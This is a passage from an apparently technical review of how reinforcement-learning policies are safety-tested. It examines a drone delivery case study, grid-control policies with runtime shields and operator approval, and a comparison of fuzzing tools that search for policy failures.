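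From successful flights, the team identified three subtasks: takeoff and navigation from point to point, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For obstacle avoidance they added a separate penalty, based on the distance $d_{\text{lidar}}$ that the drone's laser sensor measures and the required separation $d_{\text{thresh}}$:

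$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

A drone that passes 0.15 metres from a tree scores −2, and one that touches it scores −5. As printed, the formula would give a bonus beyond 0.25 metres, so it presumably applies only within that distance.

The method sets out a broad range of disturbances, but the published results cover a small part of it:

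| Disturbance | Range in the method | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 | None |
| Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% | None |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 5 frames | None |
| Actuator lag | 0 to 5 time steps | None |
| Actuator noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 | None |
| Wind | 0 to 40 mph | Five levels |
| Fog density | 0 to 1 | None |
| Obstacles | Moving obstacles | One tree and a cluster of three, all stationary |

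Senczyszyn and colleagues present a case study on navigation and landing, but they publish results only for obstacle avoidance, and none for takeoff or landing. The results therefore don't show how often the policy delivers within 0.5 metres.

In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach the same distance on the far side. The intervals below show the success rates that 20 runs can support at 95 percent confidence:

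| Condition | Success rate | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|
| No wind | 100% | 83 to 100% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83 to 100% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75 to 100% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% | 32 to 77% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% | 19 to 64% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 68 to 99% |

### What the success rate left out

The average over the five wind levels is 78 percent, which doesn't represent any of them well. The policy copes with light wind but deteriorates somewhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second. No tests were run between those two speeds, so the wind speed at which performance starts to drop is unknown.

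More importantly, the drone's recorded paths broke the 0.25-metre limit even in the easiest condition, with one tree and no wind, although it got past the tree in all 20 runs. An evaluation that counted only arrivals would have given this policy a perfect score. The team found the problem because they had to measure distance as well as success to cover the hazards on their list.

Delay can create an even larger gap between success and safety. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), learned policies with a 60-millisecond delay met their deadline in 81.5 percent of 200 runs but stayed within the safety limits in only 2 percent. Policies restricted to a set of certified behaviours stayed safe in every run. Sensor delay is also on the RL-STPA list, and this result suggests that it was as important to test as wind.

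Senczyszyn and colleagues' evidence does not support their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. One run in 20 failed at that wind speed, and the true rate could be as high as one in four. The policy also violated the separation requirement with no wind. Under STPA, a worst-case method, such a violation is a hazard whether or not a crash follows, so the policy failed its baseline test by the standard the team set at the start.

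The figures for strong wind, however, may understate the policy's ability. The simulated drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a research drone weighing about 27 grams, and a wind of 18 metres per second is faster than the mission's speed limit. Perhaps no controller could pass the tree reliably in those conditions. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) compared learned policies with conventional controllers on a racing drone and a 27-gram drone, in simulated winds of up to 12 metres per second. Robustness depended mainly on how much force the drone could exert, and much less on how realistic the training wind was. Testing a conventional controller in the delivery study would have helped to show which failures were avoidable.

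### From 55 to 95 percent

The team proposed adding wind to the training as a remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from September 2025, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 55 to 95 percent. The slides don't give the wind speed or the number of runs for the 95 percent figure, and the full paper leaves the retraining results to future work.

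The two accounts also differ on the starting point. The slides label the 55 percent condition "heavy wind", while the paper calls it medium wind (9 metres per second) and reports 40 percent for heavy wind. According to the slides, the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition, but the paper reports that it did not. The slides may describe an earlier version of the experiment, or they may be wrong.

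If both figures come from 20 runs at 9 metres per second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce one that large in about 1 of 120 such comparisons. It would also show that most of the original failures were avoidable. But training in wind may not explain the whole improvement. The paper also describes a new penalty for coming too close to obstacles, and 3 million more training steps at each wind level, which could add as many as 15 million steps to the original 20 million. A fair comparison would give a second policy the same extra training without the wind.

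The larger problem is that the new training used the same wind levels as the tests. A policy can improve at 9 metres per second without improving at 7, in gusts, or beside a different tree. When He and colleagues retrained policies on scenarios where the policies had failed, failures fell much more in those scenarios than in a fresh search for failures. The improvement here may also be smaller outside the training conditions, and a single figure of 95 percent is not enough to rule that out.

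Other drone studies avoid this by leaving some test conditions out of training. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) describes 225 simulated flights in horizontal wind, with wind records not used in training. For every flight, a conventional controller flew the same route in identical wind and sensor noise. The researchers also tested the policy in winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, above its training range of 3 to 12. *Learning to Fly* (2026) goes further, adding noise and gaps to the camera data only during evaluation, so its scores reflect disturbances that were absent from training.

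The new penalty for coming too close may not be enough either. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that penalised a Crazyflie policy for entering, or being about to enter, the safety margin around an obstacle. In simulation, a policy trained with standard PPO still traded safety for a higher reward, and keeping violations rare required a modified algorithm. The policy trained with that algorithm then avoided obstacles on the real drone.

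### Choices the analysts have to make

With RL-STPA, testers know what order to work in and why they are taking each measurement, which is more than most evaluations of learned policies offer. The results still depend on which hazards the analysts think of. The hazard list for the delivery drone includes obstacles and other aircraft, but not a person standing where the package will land. Unless someone adds that hazard, tests in simulated wind will not show how the policy responds to it.

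Testing each phase separately can also miss failures at the handover between phases. The obstacle test starts from a position that the testers chose. On a real mission, the drone's speed and position at the first tree would depend on the earlier flight, and it might arrive too fast or blown off course. Running a few hundred complete missions would be a useful check.

With only five values for each of the method's seven numerical disturbances, there are 78,125 combinations to test, or about 1.6 million runs per subtask at 20 runs each. Testing one disturbance at a time takes fewer runs, but it misses combinations such as a crosswind with a slow sensor. In the multicopter study, the uncertified policies had no safe runs when wind, sensor noise, delay and an altered drone were combined. Testers also have to judge how widely to vary each disturbance. For outdoor flight, *Vision-Guided Outdoor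 Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports varying the drone's mass by 10 percent in training, while the Delft racing team varied most physical parameters by 40 to 50 percent.

No choice of grid can make up for something the simulator leaves out. Senczyszyn and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality among their limitations, and they did not fly a real drone. In the Delft work, simulation predicted the drones' speed better than their crash rate, which suggests that crash estimates would suffer most from this gap. A test on a real drone would be inexpensive, because other teams already fly the modeled drone in their laboratories. Twenty passes around a padded pole, with motion capture to measure the distance, would show whether the policy also breaks the separation limit outside the simulator.

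## Power grid operation

Grid operators cannot let a new policy fail and learn from the result, as drone teams can in a padded arena. One overloaded power line can start a chain of failures that blacks out a region, so researchers train and test grid policies almost entirely in simulators.

### Why one overload can spread

A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage grid, which carries power from large generators to local networks. Every line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. Line loading, written $\rho$, is the flow on a line divided by that limit, so a line with $\rho = 1$ is at its limit. Voltages also have to stay close to their nominal value, often within 5 percent.

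Power divides among all available routes according to their impedance, or opposition to current, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. When a line fails, its flow moves to the others at once. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW between two cities. Each carries 80 MW, a loading of 0.8. If a storm takes out one line, the other two carry 120 MW each, a loading of 1.2. If protective equipment then disconnects one of those, the last line has to carry all 240 MW and fails too. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

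To guard against this, the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. In the example, the rule allows 200 MW in total, or a loading of 0.67 on each line. A policy that only keeps every loading below 1 can leave the grid vulnerable to a blackout if one line fails.

Operators can change a generator's set point, the voltage it tries to hold. They can also redispatch, or move generation from one power plant to another, but usually have to pay the plants' owners for this. Changing the grid's topology, or layout, costs much less. Operators can reroute power by switching off a line, or by splitting a substation so that some of its lines, generators and loads connect to one conductor and the rest to another.

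A power grid has so many possible layouts that conventional optimisation struggles to search them in real time, whereas a trained neural network can select one in milliseconds. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count 55 switching options for a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 for some larger substations.

### A voltage policy in a Chinese control centre

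In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented Grid Mind, a policy that adjusts the set points of five generators. They tested it on a standard 14-bus grid, where a bus is a point at which lines, generators and loads meet. The policy earns a higher reward for correcting all the voltages in one action than for doing so in several. It needed two actions in the eighth training episode, but by the 5,000th it corrected six bad voltages with one. It then did well on 10,000 new situations, in which loads varied at random and a line was out of service.

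Each episode was a single snapshot of the grid. Once the policy had corrected the voltages, the next episode began with an unrelated situation, so these tests could not measure the combined effect of its actions over a day. The design called for human operators to verify every action before carrying it out.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that members of the same research group then installed a prototype of the method in a control centre at the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in November 2019. The prototype received data from the company's systems every five minutes and computed set points for 12 generators around the city of Zhangjiagang, whose grid has 45 substations and about 100 lines.

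Between December 3, 2019 and January 13, 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The policy gave valid controls for 99.41 percent of them. Of the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, it fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 and improved the voltages in the other five. It also cut transmission losses by an average of 3.6 percent.

These figures come from calculations on live data, which Diao and colleagues call numerical simulations, and not from a policy in control of generators. They write that a closed-loop pilot in a small zone was still underway. The prototype's test was therefore similar to the open-loop trial on Interstate 24. Such a trial is more informative on a grid than on a road, because engineers can calculate how voltages respond to a new set point but cannot do the same for drivers facing a new speed limit. The calculation still depends on an accurate model of the grid.

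Those six weeks contain about 12,100 five-minute intervals, but the snapshots cover only 60 percent of them, and the paper does not account for the rest. The team duplicated the snapshots before shuffling them into training and test sets, so most test snapshots probably had an identical copy in the training set. The 99.41 percent figure comes separately from real-time use, but it covers about a dozen successive policies because the team updated the policy twice a week. The paper does not describe the remaining 0.59 percent, about 43 snapshots, which would be the most useful to a safety engineer.

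A later study shows that a policy can keep voltages correct while making unnecessary adjustments. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes policies trained to adjust transformers on a simulated 200-bus grid. One policy made an average of 16.2 adjustments per case. Adding a small bonus for every transformer left alone reduced the average to 10.6. Every unnecessary adjustment adds wear, but a test that checked only voltages would have missed the difference.

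### How long a simulated grid survives

In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which policies operate a simulated grid. The competitions use RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op, which advances in five-minute steps, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps, and it ends the episode if part of the grid becomes isolated or demand goes unmet. In one track of the 2020 competition, an opponent disconnected lines more or less at random, according to *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023).

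Early results on small grids looked strong. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a policy on only one scenario for the 14-bus grid, and the policy kept the grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 test scenarios. However, a real grid with the same failure rate would collapse about once every 29 weeks.

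Competition entries are hard to compare, because each team chose its own inputs and its own short list of actions. RL2Grid standardises both. Its main score is the survival rate, the share of an episode's steps that pass before the grid collapses, where 1 means a full month. These are the results for topology control with PPO, the algorithm that also trained the delivery drone, choosing among 50 preselected actions:

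| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with surprise line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with surprise failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its limit, and otherwise uses the policy. The recovery rule also returns substations to their original layout in quiet periods, as human operators tend to do. On the small grid, which has 14 substations, adding such simple rules made a good policy nearly perfect. On the larger grids, none of the three learning algorithms in the study reached 0.3, with or without a rule, which testing only on the small grid would not have revealed.

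Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, extended the benchmark to several policies that each control part of a grid, and compared them with very simple controllers on two years of test data:

| Controller | Topology, 14 substations | Redispatch, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Reconnect lines where possible, otherwise do nothing | not reported | 0.34 |
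| One PPO policy for the whole grid | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Several policies trained together (MAPPO) | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The learned policies clearly beat the simple rules. On the larger grid, where an episode lasts a week, the best policy kept the grid running for an average of 4.7 days, compared with 2.0 days when no action was taken. This is real progress on a hard problem, but the policy is still far from being a usable controller. Redispatch is also an easier task than controlling the grid's topology. MAPPO failed when Marchesini and colleagues used it to control the topology of the 118-substation grid.

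A survival rate does not measure how often a policy fails. A score of 0.67 could mean that 67 of 100 episodes ran to the end and the others collapsed immediately, or that every episode collapsed two thirds of the way through. An operator who wants to know how often the policy would black out the grid needs the share of episodes that end in collapse, which Subramanian and colleagues reported.

The score also leaves out the N-1 rule, which both benchmark papers list among the features still to add. The opponent removes lines at random, but the simulator does not check at every step whether the grid could survive the loss of any single line. In the example with three lines, a policy that held every loading at 0.8 would receive the full score in any episode without a storm.

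Marchesini and colleagues also tried to make the policies safer by penalising unmet demand, isolated areas and overloads during training. On 14 substations, the MAPPO version penalised for unmet demand and isolated areas survived 19% of an episode, and the version penalised for overloads survived 4%. In RL2Grid, policies trained with such penalties violated the overload limits more severely than policies trained without them. These results are a reason to enforce safety outside the policy.

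### A shield that simulates every action

A shield is a type of runtime guard. The guards on Interstate 24 compare a speed limit with a few fixed rules. A grid shield has to do more, because whether it is safe to switch off a line depends on the flows everywhere else. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that works as follows:

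1. The policy observes the grid and proposes an action $\tilde{a}_t$.
2. The shield simulates the next step with that action and predicts the loading $\hat{\rho}_\ell$ of every line $\ell$.
3. If every predicted loading is at most 0.98, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield vetoes it, and the controller does nothing in that step.

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \tilde{a}_t & \text{if } \max_\ell \hat{\rho}_\ell \le 0.98 \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

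The main text also describes a search for the nearest safe alternative, but in the implementation appendix the replacement is to do nothing. The policy itself can only do nothing or disconnect one line.

Malik ran 30 episodes on the 14-bus grid under normal conditions and 20 with a forced line outage. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. Peak loading is the highest loading in each episode, averaged over episodes.

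| Controller | Normal: average steps | Normal: peak loading | Outage: average steps | Outage: peak loading | Outage: vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Two-level policy with shield | not reported | not reported | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

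The shield lengthened normal episodes by 14 percent and tripled survival after an outage. It helps most in conditions that the policy handles poorly.

But the peak loading of 1.14 is well above the limit that the shield is supposed to enforce. This contradicts Malik's description of safety here as a hard invariant, a condition that always holds. The likely cause is the shield's fallback of doing nothing, which it never checks for safety. After an outage, the remaining lines may already be overloaded. Suppose one is at 1.14, and the policy proposes an action that would bring it down to 1.05. The shield vetoes the action because 1.05 exceeds 0.98, and the line stays at 1.14. A better rule would compare each action with the predicted result of doing nothing and allow any improvement.

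The two-level policy, which chooses from a preset list of switching actions, survived every outage episode in full. The shield overruled it only once in four episodes, so its survival seems to be due mostly to the policy or its list. However, Malik did not report how the policy handles outages on this grid without a shield, so the experiment cannot separate the shield's effect from that of the policy and its list.

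The experiment also needs a do-nothing controller for comparison. In the MARL2GRID-TR tests, such a controller kept a 14-substation grid running for an average of about 1,450 steps, seven times the longest episode in this experiment. The set-ups differ, and some of the runs behind that average may have collapsed early. Still, Malik's policy can act only by disconnecting lines, and when the shield vetoes an action, it does nothing instead. The shield may therefore have helped mainly by stopping a harmful policy from acting, in which case the operator would do better to remove the policy.

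Malik then moved policies trained on the 14-bus grid to a larger one without retraining. All four versions, including a plain policy with no shield, survived all 200 steps. Average peak loading was 0.87 with both the two-level policy and the shield, and 0.88 with neither. Malik presents this test as evidence for the combined design, but it was too easy to show a benefit from shielding.

Basic details of the transfer are also unclear. The paper describes the larger grid as having 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but 59 lines matches RL2Grid's 36-substation grid. It does not explain how a network trained to choose among 20 lines can choose among 59. The text also contains a leftover instruction to replace the placeholder charts. The results on the 14-bus grid illustrate well how a shield behaves, but another team should repeat them before an operator relies on the numbers.

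### When the shield's model is wrong

In Malik's experiment, the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that represented the grid. A control room's model, by contrast, contains errors in line impedances, in forecasts of demand and wind, and sometimes in the record of which switches are open.

A modest error is enough to defeat the check. Suppose a proposed switching action would leave two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, to carry 190 MW between them. The model gives them equal impedance, so it predicts 95 MW on each. The loading is 0.95, and the shield approves. If the impedance of the second line is really 20 percent higher, the first line carries

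$$190 \times \frac{1.2}{1 + 1.2} \approx 104 \text{ MW}$$

and its loading is 1.04. The shield's own log would show a safe action. A threshold of 0.90 would have caught this case, but on a busy grid it would also block many actions that are safe, including some that relieve an overload elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues studied how errors of this size affect policies. They trained voltage policies on grid models in which one line's impedance was wrong by 8 or 20 percent, or every line's was wrong by up to 20 percent, and then tested them on the accurate model. On the 200-bus grid, the policies still corrected voltages with close to the minimum number of actions, but they were worse at reducing losses. In a separate test on a model of the New England grid, a policy corrected the voltages with a single action in all 5,000 scenarios, which used ten outages that were not in its training.

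These results are reassuring about policies, but they do not carry over to shields. A voltage policy aims for a band about 10 percent wide, so a slightly worse action usually still keeps the voltage inside it. A shield must predict whether an action will cross a sharp limit, and it matters most when the grid is already close to that limit. The study also did not test errors in the record of open and closed switches. If that record wrongly shows a line as in service, the shield's prediction could be off by far more than the 9 percent in the example above.

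Because the shield looks only one step ahead, it could also fail with a perfect model. It could approve a series of line disconnections that each leave every loading below 0.98 but together leave the grid unable to survive an ordinary outage. Malik suggests simulating several steps. Checking the N-1 rule would also help, but on the 118-substation grid it would take 186 more simulations for each proposed action, one for every line.

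A tester can measure the shield's sensitivity to model errors fairly easily by putting deliberate errors into the shield's copy of the grid, leaving the simulated grid unchanged, and counting both the overloads the shield lets through and the safe actions it blocks. Malik's set-up would need little change for this, and the results would help operators choose a threshold.

### Advice and automatic action in 2026

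The best-documented tool in a European control room does not use reinforcement learning. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses it to plan the next day's switching. The tool uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for every permitted layout of nine substations. It discards the unsafe layouts and searches for good sequences of the others over the day. TenneT's regular simulation software checks the remaining 20 to 30 plans, including the N-1 cases, and operators choose among them.

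This takes about an hour, which is acceptable the evening before but useless after a sudden failure. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 percent, but that the tool works only a day ahead because of its computing time. The case for learned policies is therefore strongest in real time, and it has become weaker for day-ahead planning. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT's data to present a method that finds every optimal plan for a day within a simplified model of the grid. A learned planner would have to offer something more, such as speed or a more realistic model.

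RTE and TenneT are also partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs until March 2027. Its assistant for grid operators, AINETUS, does use reinforcement learning. Bessa's February 2026 slides, *AINETUS*, list several learned agents, a component meant to predict when an agent will fail, and a screen on which operators can adopt suggestions. The project planned to combine these parts on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026.

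CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The indicators cover a broad range, but they can serve as an adequacy criterion only when someone states what values are good enough. The component that predicts failures also needs testing, since operators may relax when it raises no alarm.

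AINETUS has since become open-source software hosted by LF Energy, a foundation for such projects, as Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reported in June 2026. According to LF Energy, the software's main use is real-time support for switching and redispatch, and voltage control is planned for later. These accounts describe development and testing in simulated environments, and none reports routine use in a live control room.

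At the LF Energy summit in Berlin on September 15, 2026, Jendrian (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, presented a second tool, which uses policies that propose switching actions immediately after a failure. The policies are trained in PowSyBl, an open-source grid analysis program that reproduces the N-1 assessment the benchmarks lack. The demonstration used a public test network rather than an operator's own grid.

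TenneT already uses PowSyBl in its new analysis platform, ReFlow, which made standard security checks at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). ReFlow checks the grid and does not choose actions, but faster checks would make a more thorough shield practical.

NESO, Britain's system operator, compared tools for optimising grid topology and found that none yet handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. It also found that a handful of transmission operators are at an early stage with machine learning.

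Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes a tool that acts automatically, though on a different task. Swissgrid, the Swiss national grid operator, uses it to predict imbalances between generation and consumption and activate reserve energy to correct them. The tool initially recommended actions to operators, but between January and May 2025 Swissgrid changed it to act without their approval, while operators review the results. Steiner does not say whether the tool uses reinforcement learning, so this example is evidence about how automation spreads in control rooms, not about learned policies.

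### Whether an operator's approval can replace testing

The argument for human approval is that a bad suggestion does harm only if somebody accepts it. This is partly convincing at TenneT, because operators have an evening to compare plans, see evidence for and against each one, and may have information that the software lacks, such as a fault that a field crew has just reported.

How well the arrangement works depends on whether operators notice bad advice, which is not yet known. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Every operator completed the tasks, some with help, and average trust was 69 out of 100. The three who rated their workload reported almost none. But the test contained no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, so it could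 not measure how often operators would reject one. The low workload ratings are also weak evidence of what the workload would be in a control room on a stormy night.

Operators have much less time after a failure. In Grid2Op, an overloaded line disconnects after 10 to 15 minutes. Within that time, an operator has to notice the problem, then read the suggestion, judge it and carry it out. At TenneT, some switching still involves giving directions by telephone. The Delft thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes operators who already face more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and information spread over many systems.

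Frequent small decisions are no easier to supervise. A policy like the one in Jiangsu, with 12 set points every five minutes, would produce 288 proposals a day, containing 3,456 numbers in total. Nobody can assess these from experience alone, so operators would rely on a simulation of the result. If that simulation uses the same grid model as the shield, errors in the model will affect both, and the operator's approval will add little protection against them.

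This gets worse as operators come to trust the policy. Suppose one proposal in 200 is harmful, or about 1.4 a day at that rate. An operator who catches 90 percent of them lets about one through each week. If months of good advice lower the catch rate to 50 percent, one gets through about every 33 hours, although the policy has not changed. A more reliable policy produces fewer harmful proposals but also gives operators less practice at spotting them.

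Operator approval also doesn't protect against a tool's failure to give advice. If operators come to rely on the tool to find overloads and it misses one, they will get no warning to review.

Swissgrid's experience suggests that human approval may not last either. Its operators were sceptical at first and hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help increase its use, and then automated the decision. That may have been the right choice for reserve energy, but an organisation that skips testing because people approve every action will lack the evidence it needs when it wants to remove those people. A record of accidents avoided under supervision measures the policy and the operators together. To learn about the policy alone, the organisation has to log every proposal, including the rejected ones, and work out what each would have done.

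A grid company can also test the staff who approve the policy's suggestions, by applying the idea of mutation testing in a training simulator. Trainers would mix harmful suggestions into a normal simulated shift, at realistic speed and workload, and record how many the staff reject and how long they take. Repeating the exercise after six months of using the tool would show whether trust had lowered the rejection rate. Until the company has measured this rate, it cannot know how much protection human approval provides, and the policy needs as much testing as it would if it acted alone.

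## Automated searches for failures, compared

If a policy fails in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random episodes has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for failures, using the results of earlier episodes to choose the next one. In a 2026 comparison of five of these programs with random testing, random testing found more crashes than four of the programs on two of the three tasks.

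### How a fuzzer tests a policy

A fuzzer takes a starting state from a pool, alters it slightly, runs the policy for one episode, and records any failure. If the altered state looks promising, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and may alter it again later. For the highway car, the pool might contain a start with a truck 100 feet ahead. The fuzzer moves the truck to 95 feet and runs the episode. If the car barely avoids the truck, the fuzzer keeps the new start, because another small change may cause a collision.

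Fuzzers differ mainly in how they decide what is promising. MDPFuzz, a method from 2022 that later work often uses as a baseline, relies on reward and on novelty. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe its algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Fill the pool with random starting states.
2. Run the policy from each state and again from a slightly altered copy. The difference between the two total rewards is the state's sensitivity.
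3. Estimate how familiar each episode is, given the episodes seen so far.
4. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three states have sensitivities of 1, 3 and 6, the fuzzer picks them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time.
5. Alter the state and run the episode.
6. If the policy crashes, record the starting state. Otherwise, add the state to the pool if it earned less reward than the state it came from, or if the episode was unfamiliar.
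7. Go back to step 4 until the time runs out.

The familiarity estimate in step 3, which MDPFuzz calls coverage, is a probability density. For an episode that passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}$, it is

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Here $p(s_t)$ is high if earlier episodes often passed near the state $s_t$, and $p(s_t, s_{t+1})$ is high if they often included a similar move from one state to the next. MDPFuzz estimates both with Gaussian mixture models, which approximate the distribution of data points with a few overlapping bell curves.

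Reward is a poor guide for a fuzzer when the policy is already good. Lin and colleagues point out that every successful episode of CartPole earns the same reward, so reward does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable success.

### Other ways to choose the next test

Some methods learn from past failures. Indago, which Biagiola and Tonella (2023) present in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trains a classifier on the episodes that the policy passed and failed during training. The classifier is a surrogate for the simulator and takes less computing time. Indago alters a starting configuration until the classifier predicts a failure, and only then runs the policy in the simulator. It found 50 percent more failures than an earlier method that generated many random configurations and ran the policy on those that seemed most likely to fail.

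STARLA, the method of Zolfagharian and colleagues, is a genetic search, which creates new episodes from the best earlier ones. It joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where both pass through similar states. It favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the policy rated only slightly above the alternatives. With equal numbers of episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures on CartPole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 on a version of MountainCar, compared with 390. But the CartPole policy failed in about a third of random episodes, so random testing was enough to show that it was unfit for use.

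STARLA's explanations may be its more useful output. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on the results to produce readable rules for when the policy fails. One rule describes a cart near the right end of its track with the pole leaning sharply right, where the policy can keep the pole from falling only by running the cart off the end.

Other methods search for novel states. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which measures how new a state is using two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on every state that the fuzzer encounters. The copy's error is small for familiar states and large for new ones.

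*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni et al., 2024) applies quality-diversity search to policies. The search can divide behaviour into a grid. For the highway car, one axis might be average speed and the other the number of lane changes. The search keeps only the lowest-reward test found in each cell, so it would keep one of a hundred similar rear-end collisions and store an unusual crash in a separate cell.

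A tester can also use knowledge of where the task is dangerous. The backtracking method in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* starts the policy near boundary states, where one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable. In the video game Super Mario Bros., the search for these states followed one successful run. In a harsher version, the tester first forces every possible sequence of actions over the last few steps before the boundary state. With five actions and three steps, that makes 125 tests per boundary state.

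Lin and colleagues begin with the hardest version of the task, such as a moon lander that starts at high speed, and place each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones. This took less than half the effort of random testing. The method suits a nearly flawless policy because it doesn't need the reward to guide the search, but testers have to know which conditions are hard.

### A replication of MDPFuzz

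The original evaluation reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with the familiarity estimate than without it. Mazouni and colleagues found serious bugs in the code. In a task where several agents spread out over a set of landmarks, for example, the pool stored the final state of each episode instead of its starting state, so the fuzzer was altering situations in which the episode was already over.

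With the bugs fixed, a simpler version of MDPFuzz without the familiarity estimate found more failures than the full version in three of the four original tasks. Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures on every task, and 33 percent more in a driving simulator. On six tasks, the full version spent more time estimating familiarity than running the policy. None of the 20 combinations of settings they tried justified the extra work.

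Both versions of the fuzzer beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was LunarLander, where the policy failed from only about 0.5 percent of starting states. When the researchers mapped four million starts, they found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should favour a search over random testing. One task is not much evidence, but the exception is worrying because a policy ready for deployment should fail even less often.

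An earlier study found that a reinforcement learning program was better than random testing at creating dangerous situations for a self-driving system. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* and found no advantage once they removed confounding factors.

### Six methods with 12 hours each

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, a quality-diversity fuzzer (QDFuzz), G-Model, SeqDivFuzz and random testing. G-Model uses a generative neural network to produce unusual tests, and SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it resembles previous ones. The comparison does not include STARLA or Indago, and it excludes the backtracking method for reproducibility reasons.

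The policies drove an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walked a two-legged robot over rough ground (BipedalWalker), and drove a car through simulated city traffic (CARLA). From random starts, they failed 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of the time. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the team repeated every run five times. The table gives the average number of unique crashes, with their share of all tests in brackets:

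| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
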